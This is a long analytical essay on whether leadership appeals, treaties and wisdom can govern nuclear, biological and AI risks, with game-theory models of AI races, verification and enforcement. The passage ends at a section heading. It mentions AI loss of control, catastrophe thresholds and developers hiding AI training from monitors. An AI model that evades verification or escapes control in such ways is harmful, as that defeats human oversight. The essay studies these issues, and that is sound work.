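# Can leadership, international cooperation and wisdom govern powerful technologies? The appeals, their critics and the reforms proposed

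## What the appeals ask for and what their critics expect

Nuclear weapons gave a handful of governments the means to kill a large part of humanity. Engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may give many more people comparable means. In response, scientists, former heads of state, popes and the chief executives of AI companies have called for better leaders, closer cooperation between states and more wisdom in the use of technology. Their critics mostly accept that these would be good, but doubt that asking for them changes what governments and companies do. Some think that asking makes matters worse.

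An appeal is a public call for better leadership, cooperation or wisdom in handling a dangerous technology. A mechanism is an arrangement that sets out who must do what, how others will know whether they did it, and what happens if they did not. With income tax, for example, the law sets what each person owes, employers report wages to the tax office, and the state fines people who do not pay. A speech urging the rich to be generous may serve the same end, but it sets no specific obligation, and nobody checks or penalizes those who ignore it. Specialists call the checking verification and the consequences enforcement. Both are hard to arrange between states because states have no higher authority comparable to a tax office.

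Political will is the readiness of those in power to accept the sacrifices involved in acting on a problem. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm; some authors set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses the narrower term "existential risk" for risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". These include extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out.

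### The gap between power and wisdom

Carl Sagan, the American astronomer and broadcaster, gave a well-known version of the argument in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined intelligent species arising on many planets and discovering that science lets them save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some limit what they may do with it and survive, while others destroy themselves. Sagan wrote that humanity is in danger "because we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and that people would have to change both their institutions and themselves to last into the distant future. How much each needs to change is still disputed.

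Ord reprints Sagan's passage about the planets and bases a book on the same idea. He argues that humanity can now destroy itself, while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". People normally learn by trial and error, but they cannot learn from an error that leaves no survivors. He therefore asks for foresight, institutions that prevent every such catastrophe, and more coordination between countries and generations than has ever been achieved.

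Both sides of the debate can claim his opening example. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship was dropping low-explosive depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. He ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On the three other submarines sent to Cuba, the consent of these two officers would have been enough. But B-59 also carried the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent was required too. Arkhipov refused and talked Savitsky into surfacing. His judgement supports the case for leadership, but he could act on it only because a rule gave him a veto, and he was on that submarine by chance. Ord concludes that humanity was lucky and cannot rely on luck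 forever.

The cosmologist Max Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, described a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. For most of history, he wrote, the wisdom could come later, as when people invented the fire extinguisher after fire and the seat belt after the car. But humanity may get only one attempt at managing nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI.

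Tegmark then asked why people manage technology so badly. Following Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, he blamed a bad Nash equilibrium more than a lack of virtue. In such an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, though everyone would be better off if all changed together. In this kind of collective action problem, a party can free-ride by benefiting from others' restraint without showing any. In overfishing, one of his examples, a crew that halves its catch while the others fish on loses half its income and saves very few fish. The wisdom Tegmark wants therefore consists partly of "ever stronger incentives" for those who develop, control and use technology. He noted that earlier societies created incentives through peer pressure, laws and economic systems.

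Anyone who objects that wisdom cannot replace incentives therefore partly agrees with Tegmark. He is less clear about where the incentives would come from. A law against overfishing works because a state enforces it, but he does not say who would enforce incentives for the states themselves.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the theme in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words published on 26 January 2026. He writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that nobody knows whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it. He has in mind a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He ends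 with a classic appeal, saying that survival depends on humanity's character and determination and that a time for courage is coming. Much of the essay, though, deals with specific defences against specific dangers. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it to readers of *Fortune* more for its remedies than for its warnings.

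Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on 15 May 2026. Ten days later the Vatican presented it, in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), as a letter on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers in the industrial age, so he evidently wants readers to compare AI with industrialisation. An encyclical carries moral authority with a very large audience but places no legal duty on any government or company.

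### The Elders' letter, request by request

The most explicit recent call for better leadership came in 2024 from The Elders and the Future of Life Institute, the think tank that Tegmark leads. The Elders are a group of former heads of state and other senior public figures. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, chaired the group at the time, and Ban Ki-moon, a former UN secretary-general, was her deputy. In *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?*, The Elders count more than 150 leaders, experts and public figures from nearly 60 countries among the co-signatories. The total has since passed 2,600.

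In the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*, the signatories begin with a diagnosis. Climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI put all of humanity at risk. The knowledge and resources to deal with them exist. Too many leaders, however, lack the political will or the capability to act, and reach for short-term fixes. From this the signatories derive five principles of "long-view leadership". Leaders should:

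- think beyond short-term political cycles;
- recognise that lasting answers require compromise and collaboration;
- show compassion for all people when they design policy;
- defend international law, and accept that no agreement lasts without openness and accountability;
- commit to hope in a shared future and not play on a divided past.

Nearly all of this describes a person's character. Voters could use it to choose between candidates, which seems to be part of the idea, since half the world's adults faced elections that year. But it would be hard to show that a leader had broken any of the five principles, because few politicians admit to lacking compassion or thinking only of the next election. The principle on international law comes closest to a mechanism. In it, the signatories acknowledge that agreements last only if others can see what each party does and hold it to account, but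 they do not say what should be visible, or to whom, for any of the four threats.

The policy requests take up one sentence: governments should agree how to finance a transition to clean energy, relaunch arms control talks, conclude an equitable pandemic treaty, and start to build global governance of AI. Each request raises questions about who would act, how anyone would check that they had, and what would happen to a government that did not comply.

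On clean energy, the signatories assign responsibility to governments in general. They don't propose how to divide the cost, which is the issue that governments quarrel about and that invites free-riding. Until each country has a share, nobody can check whether it has paid or penalise it for not paying.

The signatories don't name any states in their request on arms control either, though talks would achieve little without the United States and Russia. An observer could easily tell whether delegations had met, but they could meet for years without agreeing to any limits. Inspections and penalties would have to come from a later treaty, and the signatories don't specify what it should contain.

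The pandemic treaty is the most definite of the four, since governments either conclude a treaty or do not, and the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement the following year. But the signatories specify only that the treaty should be equitable. They leave the negotiators to decide what a country must do in an outbreak and what consequences it would face for concealing one.

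The request on AI is the least specific. Governments should "start to build the global governance needed to make AI a force for good", but the signatories do not say which body would govern, which models or companies it would cover, or what its rules would be. They also do not say what counts as starting, so a government could claim to have done so by sending a minister to one conference.

So the letter contains no mechanism. How much this counts against it depends on what an open letter is for. People often agree on a goal before anyone has designed the means, and prominent backers can give negotiators a mandate they would otherwise lack. In a statement that The Elders published with the letter, Tegmark recalled that nations had risen together before, "from banning bioweapons to rebuilding the ozone layer". Precedents are the right kind of evidence for defending the letter, but both of these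 took the form of treaties, and someone had to work out their specific terms.

The diagnosis is more open to dispute than the lack of detail. The signatories acknowledge that no country can deal with the biggest risks alone, but they mainly blame leaders who lack will, whereas Tegmark's 2016 essay mainly blamed incentives. If the essay is right, even a wise and determined president may hold back, because acting alone would put her country at a great disadvantage and change little.

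### Suleyman's ten steps and the missing "we"

Mustafa Suleyman went further in proposing means of governing technology in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with the journalist Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. The book is about containing AI and synthetic biology. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs note in *AI's Wave*, their 2024 review in Issues in Science and Technology, that about three-quarters of the book argues that containment is not possible. Suleyman then argues that it must be possible, and closes with ten steps towards it.

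Four of Suleyman's ten steps could become rules that inspectors check. He wants audits of safety measures, a slower pace of development (perhaps through export controls), governments that set standards and build technology themselves, and an international agreement on AI comparable to the treaty on nuclear weapons. A fifth step is a spending programme, an "Apollo program" for safety in AI and biology. The remaining five are closer to appeals. He wants critics of technology to help make it, companies to pursue a high purpose along with profit, people who work on frontier technologies to give containment their "gut-level buy-in", the public to build movements for containment, and all the measures to fit together.

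Suleyman acknowledges this weakness. People who write about technology, himself included, like to argue that because we build it, we can fix the problems it creates. He concedes that "there is no functional 'we' here" and responds, "let's build one." But the reasons that keep companies and states from acting together now will still be there when they try to build it.

Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They object in particular to the comparison with Apollo, citing the economist Richard R. Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. The moon landing was daunting, but everyone knew what success would look like. They think an international programme for AI safety would be a "wicked problem" even if the money were available. They also ask whether any conceivable nation or multilateral body could detect uncontained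 AI development and prevent it from endangering the world, a question about verification and enforcement that applies well beyond this one book. But they allow that recent moves in the European Parliament and the US Congress look like attempts to carry out the steps on government and treaties.

In *The Coming Wave*, published in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force calls most or all of Suleyman's steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost involved. Worley also notes that Suleyman weakens his own case by recounting failed attempts at containment, including the Ottoman effort to restrict printing. Still, Worley values the steps as a way to start a conversation, which is how Suleyman offers them.

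Both reviews rest on judgements of plausibility, and "unattainable" is too strong for some of the items. Auditors already inspect banks and airlines, at considerable cost and with plenty of bureaucracy. Export controls on advanced chips also exist, and Amodei says they "appear to mostly just work". The objection is much stronger against the steps that depend on everyone wanting the same thing. Worley also thinks Suleyman overstates the threat, and a reader who doubts the danger will naturally find a large programme against it excessive.

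### The charge that alarm backfires

Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, makes the more damaging accusation that people who want to slow AI development "cannot articulate any mechanism" by which going slower would lead to more care or better decisions. "Doomers", which he acknowledges is a rude name, are people who fear that AI smarter than humans will wipe out humanity. Many of them want a slowdown so that society has time to prepare. Landau-Taylor argues that delay helps only if institutions improve in the meantime, and he believes that American institutions are getting worse. An arbitrary delay could make superintelligence arrive in a less competent period as easily as in a more competent one.

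Landau-Taylor allows one exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the movement's founding writer, proposes halting AI until biotechnology has produced much more intelligent humans to build it. Landau-Taylor thinks this plan is impossible to carry out, but grants that it would help if all its premises were true.

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter gave a reason for slowing AI development of the kind Landau-Taylor said nobody could give. The commenter argued that if AI is dangerous, it will probably do some damage before it does anything irreversible, and slower development gives people more time between warning signs to correct their methods. This argument holds even if institutions do not improve, provided they can still react. It fails if the first serious accident is irreversible, which is the case that worries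 Ord and Tegmark.

Landau-Taylor's second argument, drawn from history, is that people who set out to warn the world about AI persuaded ambitious listeners that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and those listeners then built it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Tallinn, whose account of bad equilibria Tegmark had adopted, was another early investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped to found OpenAI months later. In 2021 a group left OpenAI, citing safety concerns, and started Anthropic. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he raised the risk that warnings would spur development with leading figures in the movement, and that they called it plausible but did not explain why the benefits would outweigh it.

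He expects the same result from lobbying governments. He argues that once officials in Washington believe AI is the key to the future, they will develop it for military purposes, as they have done with powerful technologies for a century.

The chain of introductions and investments is good evidence that alarm shaped who built AI. It is weaker evidence about timing, because it does not show how much later the technology would have arrived if nobody had raised the alarm. Amodei believes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast. If he is right, the doomers cannot have brought the date forward by much. The forecast about military development rests on a generalisation about past American behaviour, and only examining particular cases can settle it.

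Landau-Taylor proposes improving institutions across the board, with officials who understand the fields they regulate, universities free of fraud, and technology companies led by engineers who know their own production process. This is also an appeal by the standard he applies to his opponents, because he does not say who would make these improvements or what would happen to an institution that did not change.

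### Restraint between rivals

Amodei both makes appeals and criticises them. His essay gives an example of how competition could weaken voluntary safeguards. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run classifiers, separate filters that detect and block output related to biological weapons. For some models they account for close to 5% of the total cost of running the model. Some other companies have installed similar filters and others have not, and no rule requires a company to keep them. Amodei fears that companies will remove them one after another to save money. To support these voluntary commitments, he suggests outside evaluators as a possible check and says that government action may ultimately be needed.

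He is much more pessimistic about rival states. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, he writes, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he sees no way to convince them otherwise because the technology is so valuable and there is no meaningful enforcement. He makes an exception for biological weapons, reasoning that dictators do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either. Otherwise, he proposes denying China advanced chips and the tools to make them, which he calls "perhaps the most important single action we can take". The democracies could then use the few years gained to build AI more carefully.

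This proposal needs no treaty and nothing from Beijing, but it does need political will in Washington. Amodei reports that policymakers there have largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation because AI promises trillions of dollars a year. He calls this "the trap". The proposal could therefore fail for lack of the leadership that the Elders were asking for.

Other writers dispute how much Amodei rules out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with him about export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. Mowshowitz reads the essay as a commitment to keep racing, with too few strong calls to action. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, one commenter asked whether enforcement is really so hopeless, since training a powerful model may remain expensive,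 observable and possible to disrupt for decades. Another replied that developers could disguise AI systems by distributing them, and doubted that a slowdown beginning now would stay stable for more than five to ten years. Even on that estimate, a slowdown would last about as long as the few years Amodei hopes to gain from chip controls. The two commenters disagree about how visible AI training will be, a technical question that wisdom and goodwill cannot settle.

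### Five predictions

The critics' objections amount to five forecasts. They are logically separate, so some can fail while others hold.

1. Governments and companies will break promises that nobody enforces. Amodei fears this for the voluntary filters against biological weapons. Signatories that honoured a costly promise for years, with no penalty in prospect and with competitors who had made no such promise, would count against it.

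2. Rivalry will defeat restraint. This is Amodei's view of authoritarian states and AI. It would be wrong as a general rule if hostile powers had given up or capped a technology that each had good reason to want, and had kept to the bargain.

3. Governments will act only after a disaster. Tegmark holds a version of this about the past, when safety measures followed accidents, and wants the future to be different. Amodei wrote in a later post on policy that most policymakers were hard to convince while AI's radical effects were not yet present. Binding and expensive rules that governments adopted before any great harm had occurred would be evidence against the prediction.

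4. Raising the alarm will speed up the race. Landau-Taylor says that it already has, and that governments will respond to further warnings with military programmes. He would be mistaken if public warnings had led governments to limit a technology without rushing to develop it, or if the AI companies would have started just as early without the warnings.

5. Measures that need no agreement between rivals will do most of the work. Amodei expects this of export controls on chips. The test is whether treaties and joint undertakings have reduced danger by more than states managed on their own, and it has to include the unilateral measures that governments could have taken and did not.

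## What game theory says goodwill can and cannot do

Tegmark mainly blamed incentives for the poor handling of dangerous technology, while The Elders mainly blamed leaders. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when each diagnosis fits. In a simple example, two states are developing the same dangerous technology. Each chooses between restraint and racing, and the table shows what each gains for itself, on an arbitrary scale.

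| | The other state shows restraint | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 5 | 1 |

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or show restraint. If the other state shows restraint, a state gets 5 points by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. In a single round, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 if they had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) wrote that many problems between states, including tuna fishing, the ozone layer and climate change, resemble it in their basic form.

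Telling the two governments that joint restraint would be better for both changes nothing, because they already know it. A great deal of goodwill could change the outcome. Suppose each government values a point for its rival at some fraction of a point for itself. If one government races while its rival holds back, it gains 2 extra points and its rival loses 3. Restraint is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, only if the fraction is at least two-thirds. It is hard to think of a government that values a military rival's interests that highly.

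### What repetition and verification buy

Rival states usually face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each promises to show restraint until it catches the other racing, and to race forever after that. Whether the promise holds depends on how much weight a government gives the next round. With a weight of 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one round later and 0.81 if it comes two later. The weight is low if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

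A state that keeps its promise gets 3 in every round. A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, so it gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round. If each round has w times the weight of the one before, the later losses add up to 2w/(1 − w). They equal or exceed the gain if w is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Two selfish governments can keep a bargain with no authority above them if they care enough about the future and each can see what the other is doing. They must also not know which round will be the last. If they knew, both would race in that round, since no punishment could follow. That would remove the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first.

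If cheating goes unseen for three rounds, the cheat collects 5 three times before the punishment starts. Because the gain per round and the later loss per round are both 2, restraint holds only if at least half of the weight lies in the rounds after discovery. That requires w³ ≥ 0.5, so w must be at least about 0.79. If cheating goes unseen for ten rounds, w must be at least about 0.93. Inspectors who cut the delay from three rounds to one therefore make a bargain possible between much more short-sighted governments.

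Inspections can also be unreliable instead of slow, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives an exact condition for that case. With the payoffs in the table, an inspection system that has a 50% chance of catching a cheat in each round requires a weight of 0.67, and one with a 10% chance requires 0.91. The condition assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they raised one in 5% of rounds, permanent racing would begin after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody had cheated.

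The threat to race forever is also weak because carrying it out hurts the state that made it, which drops from 3 to 1 as well. Both sides would soon want to forgive and start again, and a state that expects to be forgiven has less reason to fear being punished for cheating.

And some races may have a winner, and then there may be no later rounds in which to punish cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models this for AI agreements. The first state to cheat has roughly an even chance of winning the race if its rival notices quickly, and a much better chance if it can build a lead in secret. Suppose that winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, and that losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. With even odds, any risk of catastrophe makes cheating worse than keeping the agreement. If secrecy raises the chance of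 winning to 90%, cheating is the better choice unless the risk of catastrophe exceeds 44%.

### When insight changes the game

Suppose both governments now come to see that racing alone is dangerous too, perhaps because a state in a hurry may lose control of what it builds. The payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 2. Each state then does better by matching its rival, showing restraint if the rival does (3 against 2) and racing if the rival races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, and each state is a conditional cooperator, willing to hold back if it expects the other to.

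Let p be the probability, in one government's view, that the other will hold back. Restraint then brings 3p on average, and racing brings 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice if p is above 50%. At 60% it brings 1.8 against 1.6 for racing, and at 40% it brings 1.2 against 1.4. Two governments that understand the danger equally well may therefore hold back or race, depending only on what they expect of each other.

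Cynicism can be self-fulfilling in this way. If advisers in both capitals insist that the other side will never stop, both sides race, and the advisers appear to have been right. Amodei's claim that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" is a sound prediction if those countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma it would help cause what it predicts.

Insight works only if both governments have it. If one still values racing alone at 5, it will race, and the other, knowing this, does better to race as well. Each must also believe that the other has changed its mind. A public appeal that both endorse might help with this in a way that private persuasion cannot. But endorsing an appeal is easy, and a government that intends to race has reason to do it too, because it wants its rival to hold back. Admitting inspectors would be more convincing.

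Several writers believe that the race for advanced AI is already a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues this for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the race is extremely dangerous for whoever wins it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns a payoff of 5 to joint restraint, 3 to racing alone and 0 to restraint alone, with a joint race somewhere between 0 and 3. It concludes that cooperation is far from unrealistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, since the payoffs are those of governments that already understand the risks.

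*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is, and above all how harmful each state thinks a loss of control would be. If the perceived harm is high enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If it is low, both race, and the danger of this is greatest when they are nearly level. In between, there may be a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but when perceived harm is low their model predicts the race that opponents of a prohibition expect.

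The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar three-part answer for two profit-seeking firms. Each firm can change its speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. Three numbers set the boundaries:

- α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits;
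- β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them;
- g, the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development.

The firms cannot settle into keeping pace with safety research if the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β). Racing at all times is no longer stable if the rate is above (1 − g)α. Between these two boundaries, the firms may end up doing either. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much lower disaster rate is enough to support restraint.

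In one middle-range case that Fudenberg and Koh work out, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but a firm that maximises profit will not accept it. Secrecy makes joint restraint harder to sustain in this range. If firms can see each other's models only after a delay, one firm can build a lasting lead before its rival responds, and once the delay passes a certain length, joint restraint collapses. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

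*Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), gives trust a more exact role. In its model, a firm cannot resume development once it has stopped, and it suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every stable outcome is a race that continues until disaster. If trust is middling, the firms may either stop immediately or race to the end. If trust is high, an endless race between two rational firms is very unlikely. Better monitoring does not always help. At middling trust, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, which rules out the outcome in which both stop immediately. Detection must become faster still to restore that outcome.

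### Treaties among many states

With more than two states, some can free-ride on an agreement among the others. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that countries can decline to join or withdraw from. Because no third party can enforce such a treaty, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party gains by keeping it. Barrett used two models, one of which allowed only punishments that countries would not later want to renegotiate. In both, he found that when many countries share the resource, treaties do little to improve on what countries would do without them.

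Suppose each of 100 identical countries can make a cut in pollution that costs it 10 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. No country will make the cut alone, because it would lose 7. If all of them did, each would gain 290.

A treaty with four members gives each member 12 − 10 = 2. No member leaves, because the other three would then each receive 9 at a cost of 10, so they would quit too and the country that left would lose its 2. A treaty with five members is unstable, because any of them could leave and still receive 12 from the remaining four at no cost. The treaty therefore stops at four members, and the other 96 countries benefit without contributing.

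If the benefit is instead only 0.11 per country, at least 91 countries have to join before members gain from the cut, so the treaty is broad. But with 91 members each gains just 0.01, and even if all 100 countries took part, each would gain only 1. Treaties of this kind are seldom both broad and deep.

The calculation assumes that countries are identical and face no rewards or penalties beyond the benefits of the cut itself, but negotiators can add rewards and penalties. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions could do both, but he warned that those strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred to split the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. His pessimistic result also depends on a large number of countries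 being involved. Only a few states can currently build the most advanced AI, so the calculation is more favourable to cooperation on AI than on climate, at least until other states catch up.

Communities sometimes manage a shared resource without a central authority. Dasdan summarises the conditions for this that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified in 1990 as small groups, clear boundaries on who may use the resource, the capacity to monitor, and graduated sanctions. These sanctions start mild and become harsher if someone keeps breaking the rules. They work well when monitors make mistakes, because one false accusation does not end all cooperation, as it would under the threat to race forever.

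These conditions apply to people who deal with one another for years and can see who is taking too much. In a discussion of labour standards, Dasdan says that cheap monitoring and graduated sanctions are both absent at the international level. That claim is too broad, since nuclear facilities and materials give inspectors something physical to check. But graduated sanctions, another of Ostrom's conditions, are a serious difficulty for catastrophic risk because they allow for a first offence, and a first offence with an engineered pathogen could kill millions.

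### Well-meaning mistakes and dangerous exceptions

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even among several people or governments who care only about the common good. Each can take some irreversible step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery or cooling the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too high. Whether the step is taken therefore depends on whoever is most optimistic.

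Suppose the step's true value is −1 and the errors in the agents' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. The agents are already fully well-intentioned, so more goodwill would not lower these chances, but more caution about acting alone would. If a step is as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four agents should act only if their own estimate is above 1, not merely above zero.

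Requiring everyone's consent, as on the submarine B-59, stops the most optimistic person from acting alone but lets the most pessimistic person block the rest. Bostrom and colleagues point out that any one signatory can block a good treaty if all must ratify it, and that any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Their model assumes that agents err independently, so twenty governments that rely on the same experts would be less exposed than the 97% figure suggests. The model also does not estimate how often such steps are harmful. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that acting alone is mostly beneficial. When a step is good, having more people able to take it makes it more likely that somebody will.

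The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers people who may not mean well. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

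Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability, and better leadership would help with some much more than others.

In Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them, so persuading almost everyone not to use the bomb would not be enough to prevent attacks.

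In the "safe first strike" case, powerful states have a strong incentive to attack first. A few leaders make that decision, and it could be influenced by trust, inspections and good reason to expect restraint. In the "worse global warming" case, millions of people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, which raises the same free-riding problem as Barrett's treaties.

The last kind is an accident that nobody foresees. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. Closer cooperation would not have corrected the calculation. Even countries that agreed on everything could misjudge a technology and go ahead with it, so preventing such accidents depends more on careful science than on goodwill.

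Bostrom lists four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, preventing crime far more effectively, and governing globally. He expects little from the first two. A general capacity to handle every kind of "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, would require constant surveillance of everyone. That surveillance has dangers of its own, and he does not claim to have settled whether it would be worth them. He also leaves open whether any black ball exists. If none does, the case for such drastic measures largely disappears.

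### Five conditions that block agreement

Dasdan combines many of these ideas into a checklist. The paper's title refers to its other main subject, why higher productivity has not led to much shorter working hours, but it applies the same five conditions to AI:

1. Several independent actors make decisions, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and pressing ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
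3. Pressing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
4. Every actor would be better off if all held back than if all pressed ahead.
5. Obstacles such as poor verification or the lack of a global authority prevent enforcement.

If each government does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back, a general race is the only stable outcome of a single round. Dasdan proved this and had the proof checked by computer. Earlier versions of the paper also claimed to prove that the race would persist over time. The November 2026 version corrects this and treats persistence as a hypothesis, because governments that interact repeatedly can sustain restraint if they are patient and can detect violations well enough.

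The paper reviews the usual proposals for AI, including voluntary standards, treaties, national rules and control of computing power, and names an obstacle that each leaves in place. Dasdan stresses that these assessments are "not proofs that the proposals fail". The claim that pressing ahead with AI is always the better choice rests on informal arguments, and Dasdan accepts that AI may be a trust dilemma instead. The paper also names evidence that would count against its analysis, such as a voluntary, verifiable pause of at least twelve months that included the major developers.

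The same paper's "Tragedy Index" gives transformative AI a score of 3,981, against 1,000 each for climate change, bank runs and nuclear rivalry. These scores deserve little weight. Dasdan assigned the grades by personal judgement, and the index rises with how much everyone would gain from cooperation. Dasdan acknowledges that a larger gain can also make cooperation easier to sustain, because a cheat has more to lose. The checklist is more useful than the score because it helps readers see which condition a proposal would change.

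### Which game are states in?

A government cannot learn its rival's payoffs from any of these models. In the game called Deadlock, both rivals do better when neither shows restraint than when both do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such payoffs, giving two unsafe developers 2 each per round and two safe ones only 1 each. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 each before subtracting expected losses from disaster. Safety is therefore better for both only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Governments whose estimates of the risk differ modestly can disagree about whether joint restraint is worth negotiating.

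Leaders' statements that they would support a pause also do not show whether they face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined, and answered "I think so". Amodei said that he would prefer this too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Both answers fit either dilemma, because even in a prisoner's dilemma everyone favours a joint pause, although each would gain by secretly breaking it.

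Researchers can set the payoffs in a laboratory game and watch how people play, and they can ask the public or officials how likely they think others are to hold back. Neither method shows how a particular cabinet would weigh losing its lead against a small chance of catastrophe. A leader's payoffs may also differ from the country's, since a president facing an election may gain from a race that harms the country. The clearest evidence would be whether a government kept racing when it was certain its rival had stopped. If it did, it was not in a trust dilemma, but governments are rarely that certain.

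## Experiments that compare appeals with binding rules

Behavioural economists study collective action problems by paying volunteers to play games that simulate them. They hold the temptation to free-ride constant and change one thing at a time, such as letting the players vote, showing them a moral message or having one player go first. Most studies test one such measure in a game designed for that study, so comparisons between measures are rough.

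### A pool that passes from group to group

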